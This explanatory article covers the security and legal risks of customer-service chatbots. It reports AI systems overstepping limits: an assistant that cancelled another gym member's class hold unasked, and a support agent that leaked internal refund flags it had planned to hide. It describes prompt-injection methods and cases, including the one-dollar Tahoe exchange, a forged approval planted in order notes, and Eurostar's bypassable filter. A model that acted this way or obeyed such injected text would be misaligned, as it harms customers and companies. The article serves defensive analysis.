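# Customer-service chatbots built on language models: whether to let them make transactions, and how easily they are manipulated

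## What a customer-service bot can be allowed to do, and how it can be attacked

A customer-service bot is a chatbot that a company offers to its customers for support or sales. Older, rule-based bots matched keywords or led the customer through a menu. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and they can handle a complaint in almost any wording. Their appeal, according to the trade publication Customer Experience Dive, is that they can interpret an imprecise request and act on it. Their output also varies from one run to the next, which creates security problems that rule-based bots do not have.

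A company can run a talk-only bot, which answers questions but cannot change anything in the company's systems. Or it can give the bot transactional power, the ability to change things in those systems, such as refunds, bookings, prices or passwords. The risk depends on how the bot works inside and on how much someone could gain by misusing each power.

### From a message to a payment

The company gives the model standing instructions in a system prompt, which the customer normally does not see. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using Tool Required for Customer Service*, a demonstration for programmers, instructs the model to answer politely and competently, fetch the instructions for the customer's type of problem, and get the customer's confirmation before any permanent step such as a refund. The company's software may also retrieve relevant documents, such as the returns policy, and give them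 to the model with the customer's message.

The model needs tools to do anything besides write. A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as an order lookup, that the company describes to the model by name, purpose and inputs. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that specifies the function and its inputs, and other software carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* lists account lookups and refunds for lost orders among its examples.

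Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle never arrived, gives the order number and asks for a refund. The company's software sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the customer's message. The model returns a tool call for the order record. The company's code queries the database and adds the result to the conversation: one kettle, $60, courier status "delivered". The software then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which might respond with a question to the customer, a refusal, or a second tool call for a $60 refund. If the model calls for the refund, the company's code passes the request to the payment system, which issues the refund. The code adds a confirmation to the conversation, and the model uses it to write a friendly note about when to expect the money.

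The code could check the courier status itself before releasing the money, and nothing a customer writes in the chat could change that check. If the code simply executes every call the model makes, only the model's judgement prevents a customer from talking the bot into a payment it shouldn't make.

### One stream of text

That judgement has a weakness because, each time the software calls the model, the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The sequence includes the system prompt, the customer's messages, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. It also includes the tool descriptions, which OpenAI's software, for example, inserts into the system message as text. Labels mark the source of each part, and developers train models to give the company's instructions more weight than the customer's and to treat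 tool results as information rather than instructions.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these labels. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the label. Then they ran it on a short conversation about gardening. In gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the probe assigned passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, and 83 percent when the labels were removed. When the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's, the figure was again 85 percent, and the probability that the same passages were user text was only 2 percent. The result depended on style and hardly at all on the labels.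 This is a problem for companies, which control the labels but can't stop anyone from imitating a style.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar diagnosis by David C, its technical director for platforms research. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares the problem with an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by using the database's built-in distinction between commands and data to force the form's contents to count as data. A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, with no such distinction to enforce.

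Even so, current models ignore many planted commands. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first formal measure of that separation, and all the models it tested did badly, but those models are now old. Ye and colleagues attribute much of the improvement since then to models learning what known attacks look like rather than where a text came from. If they are right, an unfamiliar attack still has a good chance of working. Their explanation is harder to establish than the probe result, but a company choosing a bot does not need to settle it, because in either case the model only tends to separate instructions from data and cannot be guaranteed to do so.

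### A ladder of powers

The harm a successful attack can do depends on which tools the bot can call. For the worst case, David C recommends assuming that the attacker has direct access to all of them. Two guides suggest how to grade those tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), considers whether the system touches sensitive data, whether it can write as well as read, and whether its actions are reversible. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that act, and adds financial impact and the account permissions a tool requires. Together, these factors sort the tools into five levels.

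At the lowest level of access, the bot only answers questions from public pages, such as what the opening hours are, how returns work, or which cable fits which phone. An attacker who manipulates it gets only text. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), by ZwillGen, a law firm that tests AI products, describes the damage from such a chatbot as usually narrow and static, though the text can still be wrong or harmful. The text may embarrass the company or contain a promise the company never meant to make. It can also be useful to the attacker. In *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), an article on CIO.com, the security specialist Nik Kale estimates that an ordinary support question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a programming request more than 2,000. Someone who uses a shop's bot as a free coding assistant therefore costs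 the shop roughly ten times as much per request as a customer.

A bot that can read the customer's own records can answer "where is my parcel?". It is still a talk-only bot because it cannot change anything, but it can now leak information. If the lookup accepts any order number, an attacker can read other people's addresses and purchases. The records also contain the company's private remarks about the customer. In a transcript from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an AI support agent was handling a refund for headphones. Its planning text included a reminder to keep the internal flags from the customer, but its draft reply cited the concerns on file about the customer's past refunds.

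Reversible changes come next, such as moving a hotel booking or pausing a subscription. Misuse here is often a nuisance that staff can put right. But a change stays reversible only until something else follows from it. A new delivery address can be corrected until a parcel is sent there and stolen. The loss can also fall on a third person. ZwillGen recounts how an AI assistant working for a gym member in Australia cancelled another member's hold on a class, without being asked to, and moved its own user up the waiting list. The assistant was working for a customer, not the gym, but the gym's booking system allowed the change.

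A bot can also be allowed to pay out money as refunds, store credit or gift cards. Attackers have an obvious gain to make here, and one who finds wording that works can reuse it or pass it on. OpenAI advises companies to have a person oversee large refunds and payments until they are confident in the agent. It puts cancelling orders in the same group, so the boundary between payouts and reversible changes is rough.

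The highest level of permission is control over an account, which includes resetting its password or changing the email address that receives the reset link. Anyone who gains this control can do everything the owner could do and can lock the owner out. Dayos, a software company in an IMDA case study, ranks password resets lower. It treats them as low-severity, fully reversible requests and lets an agent handle them without an engineer. But its users are its own staff, whereas a public service deals with strangers. To undo a wrongful reset there, the real owner must prove an identity that the company has just accepted from someone else.

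The rungs are also less separate in practice than on paper. A tool that reads records and a tool that sends emails may each look safe, but together they can email the records out. ZwillGen's testers report that they keep finding such combinations, which no one had considered when approving the tools one at a time.

### Four causes of a wrong refund

The customer with the kettle gets $60 that the company's rules did not allow. The company's accounts show the same entry whatever the cause, but this can happen in four quite different ways.

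The customer may have attacked the model. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to break the rules set by its maker or by the company deploying it. In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that the model follows in place of the company's. With a customer-service bot, the two are largely the same. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) concentrates on direct injection because the customer's typed text is the main way into such a bot, whose replies can authorise concessions and trigger changes to an account. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for instructions from a third party, which would exclude a customer who types commands to the bot.

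In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a payment description, and so never has to open the chat. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also calls this agent hijacking. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a test environment for agents, includes a support case in which the attacker adds a forged manager's approval for store credit to the notes on an order. The agent could retrieve the company's guideline, which set a $100 cap, but it treated the forged approval as overriding the guideline. Agents running the model Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the cap.

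The planted note contains no command, only a false statement that someone has approved a payment. This is close to the third cause, the false claim, in which a customer says something untrue and the bot accepts it without checking. The customer only has to say "It never arrived." The model has not confused one person's instructions with another's, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not have prevented the $60 loss. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the bot to a human support worker who wants to serve the employer but hears all day from people who may be lying. It concedes that filtering such messages poses the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In the kettle's case, the courier status would supply some of that context if the system checked it.

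Finally, a bot may give a wrong refund without being attacked. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that an agent may offer a refund it should not because of a misunderstanding, an ambiguous request or hallucination, the production of plausible but false text. Faults in the surrounding software can look the same from outside, and OpenAI's customer-service demonstration has one. Its refund instructions tell the bot to verify the purchase, while its fraud instructions tell it to offer a refund once the customer has described what happened. A bug in the code returns the fraud instructions for every kind of problem. In the sample run, the bot refunds a customer who complains about the colour of a suit, without asking for an order number. The demonstration has no real order system behind it and tells the model to make up missing values, so it is no evidence about bots in service, but it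 does show that a small coding error can lead a bot to give refunds without verifying the purchase.

The first two causes, and sometimes the third, turn the bot into what security engineers call a confused deputy: a program with more privileges than its user, who gets the program to use them on the user's behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that companies can only make confusion less likely and less damaging. It therefore matters what the bot has privileges over.

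### The dilemma

A company can protect itself by taking away its bot's power to make transactions, but customers then get worse service. A customer whose flight has been cancelled wants a seat on another one, and a bot that can only talk can only explain how to get it. OpenAI also recommends language models over fixed rules for refund decisions, because these decisions involve exceptions and judgement. Restricting what the bot may discuss can make service worse too. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* points out that such limits are hard to draw without blocking legitimate questions, and that models often fail to keep to them anyway. People can therefore still jailbreak a restricted bot.

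Giving a bot these powers makes it more useful but increases the company's risk, and some practitioners think such a bot can be broken within minutes. Kale says in the same article that anyone who has "spent five minutes with these tools" knows how to steer past a system prompt. Kale has long experience but is speaking figuratively, about customers who get free computing out of a chatbot. Getting past a refund bot's system prompt yields money only if the code behind the bot pays on request. Human support staff get deceived too, and companies still let them issue refunds within limits that other systems enforce. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist manipulation better than a person does, though using one may not always be feasible or worth the cost.

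Whether bots break "within minutes" can be measured in several ways. The number of minutes to the first break is the most vivid measure, but it depends the most on who is attacking and leaves out any time the attacker spent preparing. Counting messages removes the effect of typing speed. Counting conversations comes closer to what a company experiences, since a customer who gets nowhere can close the window and start again. An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, but its meaning changes considerably depending on whether an attack is a message, a conversation or a whole task. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent, a hundred attempts give a 63 percent chance. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and companies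 block accounts, so the formula is only a rough guide to how likely a break becomes over many attempts.

Once money is involved, how long the company takes to notice a flaw matters at least as much as how hard the flaw is to find. A flaw that takes an expert a week to find may cost one refund if the company notices within the hour, while one that a customer finds by accident can be exploited for months if every payment looks normal in the books. Attackers usually need some tries to get their wording right, and David C suggests watching for the failed tool calls that those tries leave behind. But a false claim that succeeds may leave no failed calls, since every call it led to was valid.

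## Bots that can only talk: Chevrolet of Watsonville, DPD, Eurostar and Amazon Rufus

The customer-service bots in the most widely shared failures could not pay anyone. These cases show what a company can still lose when its bot has little or no power to make transactions.

### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, had a chatbot on its website labeled "Powered by ChatGPT". The bot came from Fullpath, a start-up. According to Futurism, Fullpath supplied such bots to hundreds of dealerships. The bot answered car buyers' questions, but sales still had to go through the dealership's staff.

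Chris White seems to have been the first to misuse the chatbot. Market Realist reports that White noticed its ChatGPT label and asked it for things unrelated to the dealership, including a Python program, which it wrote. White posted the exchange on the social network Mastodon, and other people copied the screenshots to larger networks. Imitators followed, one of whom got the bot to recommend a Ford.

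The most famous exchange was Chris Bakke's. According to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?*, Bakke first gave the bot a rule for its answers that would make any offer legally binding, then offered to buy a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The bot answered, "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer — no takesies backsies." Fast Company puts the vehicle's price at $76,000. This was a very simple direct prompt injection. Bakke sent only two messages in the published exchange, though a screenshot does not show how many failed attempts came before it.

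The dealership told Bakke that the car was not for sale at that price, and the bot was removed from its website. Bakke's post had already damaged the dealership's image, with more than 20 million views according to Colombia One. The Autopian, a car magazine, tried the bots about a day after the first reports and found that they refused to answer any question unrelated to cars.

Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said in the product's defense that the company's logs showed most of the pranksters failing to move the bot off its script. That may well be true, but it would not have helped the dealership much, because its troubles came mostly from one conversation. The Autopian reported more than 3,000 attempts in one weekend, so even if 99 percent had failed, about 30 would have produced embarrassing conversations.

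### A customer with nothing else to do

The parcel company DPD had a similar embarrassment a month later, though its customer began with a real problem. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was looking for a missing parcel. Barrhead News quotes Beauchamp as saying that the bot could not give any information about the parcel, transfer the conversation to a person or provide the call centre's number. Out of frustration, Beauchamp tried to find out what it could do. It told a joke on request and wrote a poem about how useless DPD was. "After a few more prompts", it also swore. Fortune (2024) reports that the bot called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world".

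Beauchamp's case fits the definition of a jailbreak because the bot broke rules that any company would want it to keep, but his requests were fairly ordinary. TechInformed quotes DPD as explaining that an error had occurred after a system update and that the company had used AI in its chat successfully for years. Beauchamp posted the screenshots on 18 January 2024, and DPD had switched off the AI part of the chat by 20 January, according to Zeus News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'* (2024).

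The post had nearly two million views, according to Digital Trends. Switching off the AI may have hurt DPD more than the ridicule did. Information Age notes that Google had held up DPD's chatbot as a success because it resolved 32 percent of all customer queries without a human, including about 70 percent of basic questions, such as those about delivery times. If the part DPD disabled was handling those queries, staff had to take them over.

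The case also suggests that a less capable bot is not always safer. Beauchamp started to play with the bot only after it had failed to help with his parcel. If it had been able to track the parcel or transfer him to a member of staff, it might never have written the poem.

Some bots embarrass their owners without being provoked. In February 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling customers about its mother. The company removed material its own staff had written to make Olive more personable, which it thought was the likely cause, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026). Someone who saw only a screenshot could easily have mistaken this for a jailbreak.

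### Eurostar's missing checks

On 22 December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners published four flaws in the chatbot of Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and the European mainland. Ross Donald, a researcher at the firm, had come across the bot while planning a train trip. The bot handled general enquiries, and Eurostar said in City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* that it had never been connected to customer accounts.

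The first flaw was that Eurostar's server relied on the customer's browser for the history of the conversation. Every request from the browser contained the whole conversation (Hackaday, 2026), and customers can alter anything their browsers send. Eurostar had a guardrail, a filter that decides whether a message may go to the model. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025), which quotes Pen Test Partners at length, reports that this filter checked only the newest message. Someone could therefore send a harmless message, rewrite it after it had passed the filter, and have the model read the new version unchecked. Eurostar could have closed this gap by keeping its own copy of the conversation on the server or by filtering the whole conversation each time.

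The second flaw was that the researchers, once past the filter, could get the model to disclose its name and system prompt. Neither gave them access to anything, but a system prompt can help an attacker because it sets out what the company wanted to prevent and how it tried to do so.

The other two flaws were old-fashioned web faults, and they could have made the bot dangerous even though it could only talk. The chat window treated the bot's answers as HTML, the code that web pages are written in, and did not remove anything harmful. If an attacker got the model to write program code, the browser would run it as though Eurostar had put it on the page. Such code can change what a visitor sees, for example by displaying a false login form.

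To harm anyone but themselves this way, an attacker would have to get the code into another customer's conversation. The fourth flaw might have allowed this, because the server did not properly verify conversation and message IDs, as TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* explains. Pen Test Partners did not demonstrate it. According to Hackaday, the injected output reached only the tester, and no other customer's data leaked.

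mldangelo, a developer of the open-source testing tool Promptfoo, therefore rejects most of the report. On this view, a vulnerability requires that someone cross a security boundary, such as the one between two users, and that the finder show actual harm. By that standard, Pen Test Partners found expected behaviour of a language model, some useful hardening work and one minor web bug. As a judgement of what the researchers demonstrated, this seems right. But Pen Test Partners was also thinking of what Eurostar might do next. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports its warning that the same flaws could become more serious if the company extended the bot to bookings, personal information or account access. The two positions are closer than they sound, since mldangelo also holds that injection matters once a bot has privileges or data. A company that adds a booking tool to an existing bot is likely to keep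 the filter it already has, and Eurostar's filter could be sidestepped by anyone able to edit a web request.

Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws* reports that Pen Test Partners wrote to Eurostar's disclosure programme about the flaws on 11 June 2025 and again on 18 June, but received no answer. On 7 July the firm's managing partner, Ken Munro, contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn to ask for confirmation that the report had arrived, and was told that some people would regard this as blackmail. Pen Test Partners answered that blackmail requires a threat and that it had made none. Eurostar had moved to a new reporting page and process in the meantime and lost the report during the change, according to Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*.

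Eurostar says that customers were never at risk and that it addressed the issues promptly. City AM treats the flaws as fixed, while SiliconANGLE found it unclear which ones Eurostar had repaired. The report had gone unanswered for almost four weeks when Munro went to LinkedIn, which is hard to call prompt. The delay seems to have harmed nobody, because the bot had so little to give away. If it had been able to change bookings, an attacker who found the same gap could have exploited it during those weeks.

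### Free computing from Rufus

White's Python program shows another way to use a talk-only bot, as a general-purpose language model that someone else pays for. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, has become the standard example. Rufus can do more than talk, since Amazon shows it adding the ingredients for a pumpkin pie to a shopping cart, but the people who misused it wanted its text.

In July 2024, Dror and Lanyado followed up a social media post about off-topic answers from Rufus (*Bad Rufus*, 2024). They work for Lasso Security, which sells protection against such misuse. Rufus answered almost any question and, without a jailbreak, gave instructions for making a weapon. When the researchers asked what they would need for a robbery, Rufus declined to help in its text reply, but the product suggestions beneath it listed suitable items with links. The refusal had evidently not stopped the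 product search. Dror and Lanyado attributed such results to how Amazon had combined its guardrails with the part of the system that retrieves information.

In late 2025, Reddit users claimed that Rufus ran on Anthropic's model Claude behind a simple keyword filter, and on 6 March 2026 a post on X recommended it as a way to use Claude for free. Others think the model is Amazon's own Nova, or a version of Claude too small to be worth the effort. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* describes a test that was less conclusive than the title suggests. Rufus explained the difference between two families of processor on the first try, stopped partway through its next answer, and resisted every later attempt. One reader reasonably objected that a shopping assistant is supposed to compare products. *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support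 chatbot* describes a more successful test in April, which reproduced the reported misuse. The examples in circulation were a short program and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

Nik Kale's token estimates for ordinary questions and coding requests give a rough idea of what this costs, although they cover support bots in general and Amazon's real costs are unknown. A worked example by dmccreary uses prices of $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes. If every token were charged at the higher price, a normal query of 250 tokens, the middle of Kale's range, would cost about 0.4 cents, and a coding request of 2,000 tokens would cost 3 cents.

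Suppose a bot receives a million queries a month. If all of them are normal, the bill is $3,750. If 5 percent are coding requests, the bill rises 35 percent to about $5,060, and those requests account for about 30 percent of it. This fits an estimate by Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, that 5 to 8 percent of traffic can account for a quarter or more of what a company spends on running its model.

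The proportions overstate the problem somewhat, because Kale's figures seem to leave out the system prompt and perhaps a retrieved document, which the model also reads with each query. In dmccreary's example, these come to 2,200 tokens and cost 0.66 cents. If the company's software attaches them to every query, a normal query costs about 1 cent and a coding request about 3.7 cents, so the coding request costs three and a half times as much instead of eight times.

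The financial loss is small for most companies. The hypothetical bot above loses about $1,300 a month. For Rufus, a hundred million coding requests a year would cost $3 million at the same prices, whereas Amazon expects the assistant to add $10 billion to its annual sales, according to Fortune (2025). Sales are not profit, but the gap is wide enough that Amazon might sensibly tolerate some off-topic requests. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner also doubts that freeloading will "break the bank", because most large organisations either pay a flat rate or run the models themselves.

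Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asks why anyone would use a shop's bot this way, when ChatGPT has a free version and the shop's bot is probably the worst tool for the job. Kale answers that free services soon impose limits on complex work, while support bots often have none. People typing requests by hand add little to the company's bill, but a program that sent one coding request every second would cost it about $2,600 a day at 3 cents each. An attacker could do this purely to run up the bill, which security specialists call a "denial of wallet" attack. Limiting how much each visitor can use would prevent much of this cost, though Kale says most companies have not built monitoring that can distinguish a long support query from a programming job.

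### Screenshots as evidence

Two of the most popular stories in 2026 about people getting free computing from company chatbots may be false. In one, from March, a screenshot appeared to show Pepper, the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, writing code for a customer. CX Foundation reported it as fact and added that Chipotle had since corrected the fault. Chipotle's communications manager, Sally Evans, then told CIO.com that the post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not code. Evans did not answer further questions about what technology Pepper used or why the company thought the image was fake.

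In April, similar posts claimed that McDonald's assistant would debug Python programs, and one advised readers to stop paying for Claude. All of them used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fake.

The McDonald's denial has held up so far, but Chipotle's is in doubt. In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that the developer Maksim Soltan had worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with Chipotle's servers, and that another developer, Rob Dezendorf, had used this to connect Pepper to a coding tool under the name ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle then changed its product so that the connection no longer worked. Gizmodo quotes Dezendorf and two legal experts but nobody from Chipotle.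 The March screenshot could still be fake even if Pepper could write code, but Evans's broader statement that it could not is hard to reconcile with a project that depended on it doing so.

Of these cases, ChipotlAI Max also comes closest to the automated use that could make freeloading expensive. But Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that it did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs. Lev-Aritz thought the greater legal risk came from Dezendorf inviting other developers to do the same to more companies.

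Real findings can also mislead when they circulate without their dates. Fast Company places the misuse of Rufus between late 2025 and early 2026, but one of the answers it describes matches one that Dror and Lanyado published in July 2024. In that answer, Rufus refused to help find an item of clothing and then listed places to buy dangerous chemicals. A reader would conclude that Rufus was still giving this answer more than a year later, but the article has no separate evidence of that.

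The older cases are better supported because the companies behind the bots confirmed them. DPD acknowledged that the conversation came from its chatbot, and Fullpath discussed its own logs. For Rufus, journalists repeated the misuse. All of this is better evidence than a screenshot or an unexplained denial from a company with a reputation to protect, but it shows only that a bot can fail in a certain way. People post the attempts that work, so their posts are almost no evidence of how often an attempt succeeds or how long it takes, and companies tend to change the bot before anyone can measure either.

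### What the attackers came away with

Bakke got a joke that 20 million people saw, and Beauchamp got a rude poem. People who used the bots as free assistants got answers worth a few cents each. The company paid for those answers, but the money went to its computing supplier, so an attacker could not keep any of it.

Harmful text is potentially the worst of these losses, because it can hurt someone other than the company. The instructions Rufus gave in 2024 were as dangerous on a shopping site as anywhere else, and withholding payment tools from a bot does not prevent such answers. A leaked system prompt usually matters less. Dror and Lanyado obtained Rufus's prompt with a few simple questions and found that Rufus now answered some requests it had earlier refused. They do not show that the leak caused the change, and a leak does little harm to a company that keeps passwords and other secrets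 out of the prompt.

None of these jailbreaks directly transferred money or goods to the person who carried it out. The Watsonville bot called its offer to Bakke binding, but it had no way to hand over a Tahoe. The dealership's staff could refuse to honor the offer unless a court enforced it.

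## When a talk-only bot's promises bind the company: Moffatt v. Air Canada

No court ever ruled on the one-dollar Tahoe. But in February 2024, two months after that conversation, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer, Jake Moffatt, because of an answer from its chatbot. Moffatt had asked an ordinary question and believed the reply, without trying to manipulate the bot.

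### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the bot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, quotes part of the bot's answer from a screenshot. The answer invited customers who had "already travelled" to apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the airline's site, which excluded requests made after the trip.

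Moffatt bought both flights at full price, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars. An airline employee had estimated by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed when to apply for it. Moffatt applied on 17 November and spent the next few months asking for a partial refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link and did not grant the refund.

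Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the bot worked. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the answer as something an AI system made up, but the conversation happened more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bot may just as well have returned an outdated sentence that someone at the airline had written.

### Why the airline lost

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, it must have made the statement carelessly, the customer must reasonably have relied on it, and that reliance must have caused a loss.

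The duty followed from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer, and the airline's own page showed that the bot's answer was wrong. Most of the dispute was about whether the airline was responsible for that answer. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". That wording is Rivers's, although later accounts often attribute it to the airline. Rivers answered that the bot was part of the website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website.

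The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the bot, or why they should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada's third defence relied on its tariff, the contract under which it carries passengers, but failed because the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant terms.

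Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The decision contains two $10 arithmetic errors, both against Moffatt. Without them, its figures give damages of $670.88.

The decision is a small-claims ruling that other courts need not follow, and it discusses the airline's negligence in only a few sentences. In an email discussion among law academics, Steve Hedley called the analysis rather superficial, and Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, asked whether the missing terms would have held up against a consumer. The Canadian Bar Association's magazine predicted in *Proving AI's misrepresentation* that the rules on AI and corporate liability would probably not come from a small claims court. Still, the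 reasoning is conventional. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says that the decision does not bind courts in England and Wales, but that an English court would probably approach a similar dispute in much the same way.

### Authority and reliance

Apparent authority is a second doctrine lawyers could use to hold a company to its bot's words. A representative has actual authority to do what the company has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to think is permitted. If a manager privately forbids a shop assistant to give discounts but leaves the assistant in charge of the till, a customer who gets 10 percent off can usually hold the shop to it. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should also cover a bot with the company's branding and an official service role,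 and that courts can apply the doctrine without treating the bot as a person.

Rivers did not use this doctrine, which leads to a different remedy. If the bot had apparent authority, the company may be contractually bound to deliver what the bot promised. If the bot only misled the customer, the company has to compensate the customer for the loss. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that a statement can mislead someone even if it doesn't change a contract. In both cases the customer's belief has to be reasonable, so the same statement from a bot can entitle one customer to hundreds of dollars and another to nothing.

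A customer has the best claim when they honestly rely on a plausible wrong answer. Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's own site about a published discount, got a specific procedure with a deadline, and spent money because of it. But even an honest customer can lack an enforceable claim. In 2026, Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto about selling back a car that needed major repairs, and received an offer of $27,162.79 by text message. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that the message appeared to come from a salesperson. It came from a chatbot, and the dealership withdrew the offer as an error and offered $20,000 instead. UCDA, an association of used-car dealers in Ontario, believes that no enforceable contract arose, because Giacomelli had asked for more instead of accepting and a business can generally withdraw an offer that nobody has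 accepted. UCDA represents dealers, but its argument is sound on these facts. According to Jalopnik, the dealership honoured the first figure anyway after the broadcaster CBC asked about it.

A customer who persistently pressures a bot into making a promise has a much weaker claim. The best-known example comes from a small British business whose owner described it in a Reddit post on 6 February 2026. According to Hinojosa's summary, a customer spent an hour persuading the bot to create a discount and repeatedly raise it, until it reached 80 percent and the bot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer still paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and wrote the code in the comments field. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

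Everything known about this dispute comes from one anonymous person with an interest in it. dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* relies on that person's post and confuses matters by reporting that the customer "scored" £8,000 worth of goods. No transcript is public, and there is no sign of a court case. The bot's job is also uncertain. The owner wrote in later comments that it was there to answer questions outside working hours, but dev.ua says it could also register orders. That would give a customer somewhat more reason to think it could agree a price.

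If the account is accurate, the customer would probably lose. Bargaining is lawful, and the shop might find it hard to disown a modest discount offered after a short exchange. But this customer had watched the bot raise its offer repeatedly and then seen the shop's system reject the result, so he or she could hardly have reasonably believed that the shop had agreed to 80 percent off. The customer also had little loss to claim, because the deposit was refunded.

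Chris Bakke's claim to a one-dollar Tahoe would fail more clearly. Bakke had told the bot to describe its offers as binding, so that wording was not evidence of what the dealership intended, and no sensible buyer would believe that a dealer sells a new car for a dollar. Bakke also spent nothing in reliance on the offer, so even a successful misrepresentation claim would have had no loss to compensate.

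### Rulings and rules in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed ruling since Moffatt comes from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, which decided a case against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment business, on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. A visitor had asked Aesthetify's bot whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The bot said they were, and in further answers gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the company's website had never said they had, so the bot had made it up.

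Aesthetify argued that the bot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. The court rejected all three arguments and held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct, because the company had put the bot on its site and could control how it communicated. The court cited how easily the company had corrected the bot after the complaint as evidence of that control. It also found no basis for assuming that consumers distrust such answers, and observed that a company expecting distrust would be unlikely to have installed the bot.

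The ruling orders the company to stop, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation, and awards no compensation to any customer. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed it as not final because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The court also left open whether a company is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with slanted questions, a situation close to the British shop's. The Hamm judgment therefore does not help a customer who has talked a bot into a discount.

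In June 2026, a court in Munich ruled similarly on Google's AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries for themselves. The case concerned search, not customer service, and Security Management reports that Google planned to appeal.

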